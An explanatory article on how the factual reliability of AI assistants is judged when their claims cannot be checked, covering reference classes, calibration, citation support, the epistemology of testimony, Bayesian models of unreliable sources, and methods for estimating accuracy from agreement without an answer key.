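# How the factual reliability of AI assistants is assessed when their claims cannot be checked

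## What it means that an AI answer cannot be checked

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's search results) answer factual questions in ordinary prose. They run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then generate text. An assistant's factual reliability is how often its answers of a given kind are correct. This is fairly easy to measure when someone knows the right answers. But the person asking often doesn't, and researchers who audit assistants keep finding claims (single statements that are either true or false) that their reference works neither confirm nor contradict. Users and researchers then judge by proxies, observable things that stand in for correctness, such as a citation or a confidence score.

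Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article. The museum actually opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported it the next day. The overview linked to three pages: a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date; a travel blog with inexact information; and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year. A reader who clicked on every link would have been no surer whether 1987 was right.

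### Uncheckable for whom

Anyone with the *Gleaner*'s back issues could check the date, but someone with only a phone and two minutes could not. So it makes little sense to call a claim uncheckable without saying who cannot check it, and the word covers three different situations.

The Marley reader's case is probably the most common. The answer exists, but the user lacks the time, access or skill to find it. Missing skill is the hardest of these to make up for. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this problem by asking high-school graduates to judge AI answers to questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument about the answer, but mostly not enough to work the answer out themselves.

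An evaluator has more time than a user but may still find no source that settles a claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles, and compared the claims in a sample of them with Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable, meaning that the evidence the audit retrieved neither supported nor contradicted them. An unverifiable claim may still be true, so the share of correct claims could be anywhere from about 68%, if all the unverifiable ones are false, to about 99%, if they are all true. The audit alone can't narrow that range, but checking other sources might. Saeed and Razniewski also point out that unverifiable claims may become verifiable as reference works grow.

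Some questions cannot be settled by anyone yet. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, including whether therapies that target the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer includes the likely mechanism and the fact that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial. Nobody can grade a flat yes or no, but the claim that such a therapy has proved effective is false today.

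Telling an open question from one that is merely hard to look up can require a search for later evidence. When Jeong's system classified questions only by how the source paper had framed them, it labelled none as answered. A second pass that searched for follow-up evidence changed the status of 56.5% of a 200-question sample.

Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check a proof that hardly anyone can follow. There is no equivalent check for a fact such as a museum's opening date. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies a proof 17 million lines long, which Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes as almost unreadable by humans.

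### One answer, many sets

The answer "1987" was wrong. Reliability is a property of a set of answers, so figures such as 91% or 85% don't apply to a single answer, which is either correct or incorrect. The asker could have known in advance how often similar answers are correct, but that rate depends heavily on which answers count as similar.

A single AI answer can be placed in several groups, each with its own accuracy rate. Oumi, an AI company, ran 4,326 questions through Google for the Times. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI built with an answer key. Google's AI overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer model. Which figure applies to the Marley answer therefore depends on when somebody asked, which most users would have no reason to think about. The Marley answer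 also belongs with the answers that link to Facebook. Oumi found that overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were not. If those percentages are shares of answers, combining them with the February result gives an accuracy of about 88% for answers that cite Facebook. Accuracy might be much lower for answers about small museums outside the United States, and the overall score can't rule that out.

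A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." The 91% figure would understate the accuracy ordinary users get if their searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions, and overstate it if they are harder.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is much older than AI. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, explain it with an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within the year. The insurer can only count deaths among people who resemble Alice. Nobody is identical to her in every respect, and there are many ways to relax that requirement, each giving a different death rate. They also retell a puzzle about a rodeo that most spectators entered without paying. The share who failed to pay was 99% among all spectators, 10% among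 former Boy Scouts and a third among Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so there is no record for the group that fits him best. The data support several answers to how likely he is to have paid, and give no basis for choosing between them.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in bulk. If two predictors disagree about a large number of cases, one can collect those cases, see how they turned out, and correct whichever predictor did badly. This should help an evaluator who scores thousands of answers more than a user with one. But the method requires known outcomes, which uncheckable claims lack. The evaluator has to use outcomes from questions with known answers instead, and hope that the two kinds of question are alike.

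Each proxy is a way of choosing the set of answers with which a new answer is grouped. A track record groups it with the assistant's earlier answers to questions that have an answer key. Agreement groups it with answers that several models, or several runs of one model, have in common. Stated confidence groups it with other answers given at, say, 80%. Source credibility, which rates a publisher or web domain regardless of the particular claim, groups it by who published the cited page. Support groups it by whether a cited page states or implies the claim. A proxy is useful if accuracy differs between its sets and the new answer resembles those used to measure that difference. Agreement can mislead, for example, if two assistants learned from the same source. A second assistant that had learned from the same muddled Wikipedia article might well have given 1987 too, and the asker would have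 counted that as confirmation.

Explanations are also a tempting proxy, since an assistant will supply them on request. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. When an explanation arguing for the answer was added, those figures rose to 74.0% and 58.0%. Most of the extra acceptance went to right answers, and with 25 people in each condition, the four-point rise for wrong ones could easily be chance. The results are therefore slightly more favourable to such explanations than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that they persuade without informing. Still, participants who saw only an argument for the answer accepted more than half of the wrong answers, compared with 46.9% among those who saw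 arguments both for and against.

### Confidence and calibration

Some assistants give a numerical confidence with an answer. The obvious test of these numbers is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 65 of them are right. A calibrated assistant would have got 80 right, so this one is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Someone who knew this could correct the confidence on all 100 answers to 65%, but that would not help anyone find the 35 wrong ones.

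Suppose another assistant also gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, and exactly 80 are right. Of the 100 questions, 80 are about geography, with 70 answered correctly, and 20 are about medicine, with 10 answered correctly. The assistant is underconfident on geography and overconfident on medicine, but the two errors cancel out, so it looks perfectly calibrated overall. A patient who trusts the 80% on a medical question because "the model is well calibrated" is relying on the results for all 100 questions, when only half of the medical answers were right.

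The same thing can happen within a single subject. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studied a predictor of whether answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were right, after adjusting it to be calibrated topic by topic. Among computer-security answers that it scored between 70% and 80%, the predictor looked well calibrated, with an average score of 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers right. The paper then split these answers by whether the reasoning that the model wrote before answering had considered several plausible answers. Where it had, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the scores in the two groups were nearly identical.

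The technical remedy is multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. It works only for groups that somebody thought to define or could find in the data, and that have enough marked answers.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured both, assessing confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. A human tester got only 70.5% right but still had one of the three best Brier scores. A less accurate respondent may be more useful to someone who can't check the answers, provided it expresses more doubt about the ones it gets wrong.

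*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise confidence figure too much even when calibration is good on average, and that calibration may carry over poorly to specialised fields. The paper lists these as limitations, not results, but the medical example above shows how both problems could occur together.

### Correct, supported, credibly sourced

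An answer with links can be correct, supported or credibly sourced, and these three properties are easy to confuse. It is correct if it is true, supported if a cited page states or implies it, and credibly sourced if the cited pages come from publishers with a good rating. Almost any combination of the three occurs in real answers.

An AI agent that Jeong audited stated that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine had stayed at about 91%, which is roughly correct, but the real journal article it cited was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The Miami Herald describes the reverse case, a false claim that its source fully supported. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, and a day later Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, citing the win. In a third case, someone asked what year the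 cellist Yo-Yo Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. An AI overview linked to the Hall's own website, which lists Ma, but answered that there was no record of his entry.

The Marley answer is a harder case because its Wikipedia link did contain the year 1987. On a literal reading, the link supported the wrong answer, but it would also have supported the right one.

Sources can also support claims to different degrees. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grades support on five levels because a yes-or-no judgment handles some cases badly, such as when an answer takes a claim from a well-chosen source but drops a crucial qualifier or reverses the claim's direction.

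*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that of 1,609 overviews whose citations Oumi could trace, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. This gap overstates the problem for someone who wants only the answer to their question. Oumi judged correctness on that answer alone, but counted an overview as fully supported only if every claim in it had backing. An overview that gave the right year for a building but added one unsupported remark about it would not count as fully supported. AI models did the marking, and people checked a small sample by hand.

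### Memory and search

The proxies available to a user depend on how the assistant produced the answer. A model working from trained memory looks nothing up. Training has adjusted billions of numbers inside it so that it continues text in likely ways, and when someone asks about the Marley museum, it generates a likely continuation. The user therefore has no source document to read or rate. The model may still give a reference, but it generates the reference the same way as the rest of the answer. The remaining proxies are the track record, agreement, stated confidence and any explanation the model offers.

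With web search, the system retrieves pages, places text from them in the model's input, and has the model write an answer with links. Assessment can then consider whether the sources are credible and whether they support the answer. But the model can still mix the retrieved text with what it remembers from training. Saeed and Razniewski kept search out of their encyclopedia because retrieved passages make it hard to tell which content came from the model's memory. Webb, writing as an outsider, acknowledges a similar difficulty, since Google may give its model more text than the overview's links show. A link under a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence came from that page.

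A model's accuracy when it works alone doesn't necessarily match its accuracy when it searches first. In Google's testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, but the company told the Times that AI Overviews, which search first, were more accurate than the same model working alone. The 28% error rate therefore doesn't measure the reliability of the system that answered the question about the Marley museum.

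## What a track record on some subjects shows about others

The problem of judging an informant whose answers one can't check is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard modern form in *Experts* (2001), in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he would rely on and no time to become an expert himself.

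Most of what experts tell a novice is esoteric, meaning that the novice can't find out whether it is true. But a statement that is esoteric from one position can be easy to check from another. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone outside in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments the experts offer, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

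### The five kinds of evidence, applied to an assistant

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't answer them, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. Goldman is more wary of quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. AI assistants nearly always reply this way, and Magnus explains in *On trusting chatbots* why this is a particular problem. People who can talk like physicists have usually learned some physics, so their style is a fair guide to their knowledge. A language model learns to produce text that looks like an expert's, and it can do so whether or not the content is right.

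Agreement among experts is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two assistants trained on much the same text may meet this condition on only some questions.

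Third-party ratings of an assistant include test scores, rankings, reviews and the reputation of the assistant and its maker. Goldman distinguishes people who are experts from "reputational" experts, whom others widely believe to be experts. Credentials help connect reputation to expertise, because examiners grant a degree once they are satisfied that the student has mastered the field's methods. A student who passes a medical exam has normally learned a lot of medicine that wasn't on it, but it is much less clear how well a language model that passes the same exam would answer other medical questions.

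The maker's reputation is even less specific. It covers several products, and people may have based it on how pleasant the assistant is to use. Goldman allows novices to infer that the students of proven experts are probably competent too, and one could similarly expect a company's new model to be about as good as its last. This is a sensible first guess, but Magnus points out that makers may change their chatbots between one conversation and the next, and that the reliability of ChatGPT implies nothing about the reliability of Gemini.

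Interests are often easier to find out about than competence. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant's maker also has money at stake, so a user might reasonably take more care with answers about the maker's products or its competitors. This helps with very few questions, though, because nobody profits from an error such as getting the opening date of the Bob Marley museum wrong by a year. People who write the pages an assistant retrieves have interests too, as the self-declared hot-dog champion did.

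Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see that it works after the technician has left, and repeated success is unlikely to be luck because a repair can go wrong in so many ways. Assistants build up such records every day, because users can see whether code runs or a recipe works. But the answers that get checked this way are an unrepresentative sample. A programmer may watch an assistant succeed hundreds of times on code and then ask it for a historical date, which no later event will confirm.

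### Whether an assistant deserves trust by default

All five kinds of evidence require the novice to trust somebody. To use a test score, for example, he must trust whoever wrote the answer key. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) makes a related objection to Goldman, that his criteria are ways of extending our trust and can't replace it. This raises the question of how much trust a hearer may start with.

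The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to. Non-reductionism fits the way we take directions from a stranger in a foreign city, but it also seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger one knows nothing about, which looks gullible.

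Some reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, but its reliability varies too much for that. Friends, for example, are very reliable about which music they like but often much less reliable about politics. Other reductionists therefore ask only whether a particular speaker is reliable on this occasion, about this kind of thing. The same question makes sense for an assistant, and an overall accuracy score isn't enough to answer it.

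Goldman avoids taking sides by pointing out that evidence about the speaker can outweigh any default. Suppose you are sitting with your eyes closed and hear someone describe the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Learning that an assistant answered from memory, without looking anything up, should also reduce a user's trust, but not eliminate it, since a model's memory contains much that is correct.

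Philosophers also disagree about whether AI output is testimony. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present language models lack the ability to transmit knowledge, which asserting something requires. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that asserting something is an act and only a moral agent can answer for its acts, so nobody can hold a machine to account for its output. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes the output as derivative, in that a model inherits traces of what people once told each other, but no speaker in the present conversation takes responsibility for the result.

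Other philosophers think these arguments rely too heavily on the human case. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea of AI testimony and rejects the compromise term "quasi-testimony" as unnecessary. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, proposes that for practical questions we treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are.

This dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because they need evidence of accuracy either way. If AI output isn't testimony, a default right to believe testimony doesn't cover it. If it is testimony, the default is weak, because most users already know that assistants make mistakes. Magnus is happy to believe a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, without needing a theory of assertion. Responsibility does make some difference. A doctor can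 lose her licence for careless advice, which is a reason to expect care from her even if her record is unknown, but the assistant itself faces no comparable penalty.

### A model of a source that may be unreliable

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* uses a simple probability model to show how trust in a source combines with the plausibility of its claim. They developed the model for scientific instruments, but it applies equally to a person or an assistant.

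Let h be the probability, before the source has spoken, that the claim is true. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable. For simplicity, the model treats reliability as all or nothing. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and never asserts it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true.

If the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable source certainly will and an unreliable one may. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, so the probability is (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the claim is true once the source has asserted it:

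h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

Suppose r is 0.6 and a is 0.5. The assistant then asserts a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. If the claim's prior probability (h) was 0.5, the assertion raises it to 0.80. If h was 0.05, the assertion raises it only to about 0.17. Whether an equally trusted assistant's assertion justifies belief therefore depends on how probable the claim was beforehand.

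Hearing the claim should also change the user's trust in the source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the new probability that the source is reliable as hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]. This probability stays at 0.6 in the first example and falls to 0.13 in the second. Trust rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller, whether or not the claim is true. So a user who is confidently mistaken about something will lose trust in an assistant that corrects her.

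*Low prior probability and witness reliability* uses a lottery to show that a low prior probability alone can't be a reason to trust a witness less. Each number is very unlikely to win, but that doesn't mean we should distrust anyone who reports the winning one. The model gives the same result if a is chosen properly. In a lottery with a million tickets, someone inventing a result has only about a one-in-a-million chance of naming this particular number, so a is as small as h. Trust therefore stays where it was, and the reported number is about 60% likely to be right.

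Questions about dates are somewhere in between. Suppose a museum could have opened in any of 50 years, all equally likely, so h is 0.02 for each. If an unreliable assistant would pick a year at random, a is also 0.02, and an answer is about 61% likely to be correct. But if one year is a common guess that an unreliable assistant would give 30% of the time, a is 0.3 for that year, and an answer naming it is only about 11% likely to be correct. An assistant that doesn't know a date is more likely to produce a plausible year than a random one, so the second calculation may often be more accurate.

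The model does not specify where r comes from. One option is to raise or lower trust in a source according to how well its claims fit what one already believes. Merdes and colleagues used two models to simulate agents that did this over ten reports from one source. Agents that began with no useful knowledge of the subject ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of an agent whose trust never changed. If they slightly trusted a systematically wrong source at the start, they also failed to discover that it was wrong. The researchers conclude that neither model solves the problem when there is no relevant record of past success. A user therefore learns little about an assistant from finding that its answers sound right, and needs answers that she or someone else can check.

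### Quizzing the assistant on a familiar subject

Users are often advised to test an assistant themselves. *How do I know if AI's answer is good or garbage?*, an online guide, suggests asking a question about a subject you know well before asking about one you don't. The result is supposed to give you a baseline for the assistant's reliability.

One question gives almost no baseline, because even an assistant that is wrong half the time has an even chance of answering it correctly. Suppose a user asks 30 questions and all 30 answers are correct. If the assistant's true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)³⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 9.5%. A perfect score on 30 questions therefore rules out error rates above roughly 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, but the user still can't tell whether the assistant is never wrong or is wrong one time in fifteen.

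The bound shrinks slowly as the quiz gets longer.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Error rate could still be as high as (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

One mistake in 30 answers raises the bound from about 10% to about 15%. All these figures also assume that the user marks correctly and that her questions are a random sample of the kind she wants to know about. Her questions are almost never such a sample, because she can only ask ones whose answers she knows.

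Magnus gives an example from 2023 using ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. It gave fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but did badly on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. Someone who knew about inductive risk and tested the chatbot on it would have had good reason to trust the next answer, which was wrong. Newer models may well get this thesis right, but there will be other subjects on which little has been written.

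Magnus argues that it would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ended exactly where one's own did. An assistant's knowledge, though, may end close to where the user's does, because people and language models both learn most easily about things that many others have written about. A user who has spent years on an obscure hobby, however, can ask much harder questions than most users can, and her quiz may make the assistant look worse than it is on ordinary subjects.

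The quiz can also affect the answer that follows it. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, it wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible. The model generated its answer from text that included the earlier exchange. A user who quizzes an assistant would do better to ask the real question in a new conversation.

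### Choosing the comparison set

Even with a longer quiz, or a professional one, the user must still decide which of the marked questions resemble hers. This is the reference class problem again, and requiring a closer match leaves fewer answers to judge by. Suppose the 30 questions were divided equally among five subjects, one of which was medicine. For a medical question, the six medical answers are the most relevant, but six out of six rules out only error rates above 39%. Using all 30 answers brings the bound back down to 10%, but requires assuming that medicine is like the other four subjects. A narrower set, such as questions about drug doses for children, might include no marked answers.

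The mix of questions in a test matters as much as their number. An assistant might be right 98% of the time on well-documented subjects and 60% of the time on obscure ones. It would score about 94% on a quiz where nine out of ten questions covered well-documented subjects, but only 79% of its answers would be right for a user who asked about obscure subjects half the time.

Knowing what causes an assistant's errors helps us decide whether to treat two questions as alike. *Evaluating expertise*, an essay on when to defer to experts, contrasts "black box" judgments, which use only an expert's past accuracy, with "clear box" judgments, which look at how the expert reaches conclusions. Knowing how an expert works gives a better idea of how far her expertise generalises. A surgeon's record at one hospital helps predict her results at another because she takes her training and habits with her.

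An assistant's accuracy probably depends partly on how much people have written about the matter, whether the facts have changed since training, whether the system searched the web, and whether the answer is an exact figure or a general idea. Questions in the same school subject can differ in all of these ways. Asking when the museum in Kingston opened may have more in common with asking when a small library in Norway opened than with asking for the capital of Jamaica. Assistants do perform differently on different subjects, but the subject is only a rough guide to how hard a question is. A user choosing questions to compare with her own should therefore look first for ones that are about as obscure and that the system answered in the same way, with or without a web search.

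### Carrying distrust from one subject to another

In the spot test, a reader who finds a source reliable on a familiar subject extends that trust to an unfamiliar one. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) complained that newspaper readers don't extend distrust in the same way. A reader finds an article on a subject he knows well full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, which Crichton called "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader then turns to national or international affairs and forgets what he has just learned about the paper. Crichton named this the Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, after the physicist with whom he had discussed it, and admitted that he used a famous name to make the idea sound more important. According to Geer (2015), he made the remark in a speech at the International Leadership Forum in La Jolla, California, on 26 April 2002.

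His remark is an observation and an argument without data, and it would take experiments to show whether people really behave this way. Whether it is good advice depends on why the article was wrong. Errors on the show-business page are a good reason to doubt the foreign news if the paper never checks its facts, but not if it simply has a poor show-business reporter, because someone else writes the foreign news.

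An error on one subject can raise the error rate a user should expect on another. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an assistant is careless, with 30% of its answers wrong on every subject, or careful, with 5% wrong on every subject. She expects 17.5% of its medical answers to be wrong. She then checks one answer about film history and finds it wrong. She should now think it 86% likely that the assistant is careless, and expect about 26% of its medical answers to be wrong. If its accuracy on film were unrelated to its accuracy on medicine, her estimate would have stayed at 17.5%.

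A correct answer about film would have lowered the figure only to about 16%. When most answers are right anyway, one mistake is much more informative than one success. Crichton's advice therefore has a stronger basis than the spot test, at least where errors on different subjects share a cause.

The same assistant answers questions on every subject, so some causes of error apply to all of them. If an assistant invents a reference to a journal article, the user has good reason to check its references on every subject. The same applies if it makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Other mistakes provide little evidence about unrelated questions. For example, an assistant working from memory may name last year's officeholder because an election took place after its training ended. That mistake is a reason to doubt what it says about other recent elections, even in countries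 the user has never asked about, but not its account of photosynthesis.

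## Estimating accuracy from agreement when there is no answer key

A track record requires somebody to have marked at least some of the answers. Statisticians have found that even when nobody has marked any, comparing several respondents' answers can sometimes show how accurate each respondent is.

Take three models that answer the same long list of yes/no questions. Let p be a model's accuracy and let q = 2p − 1, so that q is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that flips a coin. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens at the rate p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and doubling this and subtracting one gives

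2 × agreement − 1 = q₁q₂

Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three models give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose models A and B agree on 82% of the questions, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 74%. The product of the q values for A and B is then 0.64, and the other two products are each 0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of A's q. So A's q is 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.90. The same steps give accuracies of 0.90 for B and 0.80 for C.

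The agreement rate between two models isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. A rate of 82% could come from two models that are each 90% accurate, or from a perfect model and one that is 82% accurate.

### When the models share a mistake

Now suppose all three models share some misconceptions, so that they give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions and behave as before on the other 90%. A's true accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.81. But the shared mistakes count as agreement, so agreement rises to 83.8% for A and B and 76.6% for the other pairs, and the method's estimate of A's accuracy rises from 0.90 to about 0.91.

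Adding models can reveal some violations of the method's assumptions, but not all. Four models give six pairwise agreement rates for estimating four unknown accuracies, so some violations show up as a bad fit. But if four equally accurate models all had the misconceptions above, every pair would agree at the same rate, and the fit would be perfect.

Independence can also fail without any misconceptions, simply because some questions are harder than others, as they are in any real list. Suppose every model gets the easier half of the questions right, and on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each model's accuracy is 80%, but the method estimates 86%.

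The method also works only if the models are more accurate than chance. The agreement rates in the first example fit accuracies of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 just as well as 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, because models that are nearly always wrong on yes/no questions also agree with each other. Better-than-chance accuracy is a reasonable assumption for most questions, but a less safe one for questions about popular myths.

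*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that more unlabelled data can't solve the problem of shared errors. If two models both accept a claim and reject its opposite, their verdicts look the same whether the claim is true or false. Without an assumption about which claims are true, the only shared errors anyone can be sure of are contradictions. For example, if two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share a mistake, and a person could detect it without knowing which number is larger.

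Checking for contradictions finds some shared errors but misses most. On three of their datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that 8% to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone established lower bounds of only 2% to 11%.

### From patient records to language models

The standard method for estimating accuracy without an answer key comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to know how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response isn't available.

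Their procedure can start by treating the majority's answer to each question as probably correct. It then counts how often each observer gives each answer when the provisional answer is yes, and again when it is no. These counts give each observer a table of error rates. The procedure then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Unlike the three-model calculation, it can handle questions with more than two answers and observers who say yes too readily. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes the same steps for computer classifiers and still assumes that their errors are independent.

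If that assumption fails and most of the observers share a mistake, the loop treats the mistake as the correct answer and lowers its accuracy estimate for the one observer who was right.

Later researchers made the same estimates in other ways. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, generalised the three-model calculation to many yes/no classifiers. They used the fact that, under independence, the covariance between any two classifiers is the product of one number for each, like q₁q₂ above. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, borrowed a method from the assessment of medical tests that needs only two classifiers but uses two datasets with different proportions of true cases. Each dataset supplies three independent frequencies, and the six together are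 enough to calculate how often each classifier is right on true cases and on false ones, and the proportion of true cases in each dataset.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with logical constraints. For example, if a classifier labels an animal both a fish and a bird, at least one of the labels must be wrong, regardless of the other classifiers' labels. The method estimated accuracy to within a few percent on four real datasets, which shows that it can work when the classifiers err differently enough and the subject has firm rules. Few such rules link a fact like a museum's opening date to other facts.

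Researchers now apply these methods to language models, especially to panels of models that grade other models' output. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's method sorts items into separate classes, while the quality of an answer may vary continuously. The resulting loss remains however many items the panel grades. Shared errors appear to be the bigger problem. On a dataset of film reviews, Gorbett and colleagues found that, for most pairs of models, the Dawid–Skene method underestimated how often both accept the same false claim.

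### Rewarding honest reports

Dawid and Skene take the answers as given, while economists have asked how to reward people so that they answer honestly when nobody can check. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores each respondent by how well their answer predicts another respondent's.

Suppose Ann and Ben each form an opinion on a yes/no question, each is right 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely. If Ann thinks the answer is yes, there is a 68% chance that Ben does too. The organiser uses Ann's report to calculate how likely Ben is to give each answer, then pays Ann the logarithm of the probability of the answer Ben gives. This logarithm is negative, so a real scheme would add a fixed payment. If Ben is honest, Ann averages −0.63 by reporting what she thinks and −0.90 by reporting the opposite.

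So honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them gains by departing from it alone. Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. If both always say yes, each gets −0.39, which is more than they would get by both being honest. If both always say the opposite of what they think, each gets the same as if both were honest.

This form of peer prediction also requires the organiser to know the probabilities. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this by asking everyone for their own answer and a prediction of what share of people will give each answer. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share (a geometric average), so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

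Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). If 65% say yes, and people predicted on average that 75% would, then "yes" scores log(65/75), or −0.14, and "no" scores log(35/25), or 0.34. Respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do. Each respondent therefore expects the average prediction to be too low for her own answer. The argument assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and expect the others to be honest. If everyone else is using a code, an honest answer may not score best.

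"Truth" here means sincerity, so a roomful of people who all sincerely believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania would be in equilibrium. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues went further and proposed a way to find the correct answer to a single question. People answer the question and predict how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital, that answer is "no". This works if the people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people don't. A group of assistants with the same misconception might have no such member. *bayesian truth serum*, an MIT laboratory web page, describes projects that apply the serum to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, among other things.

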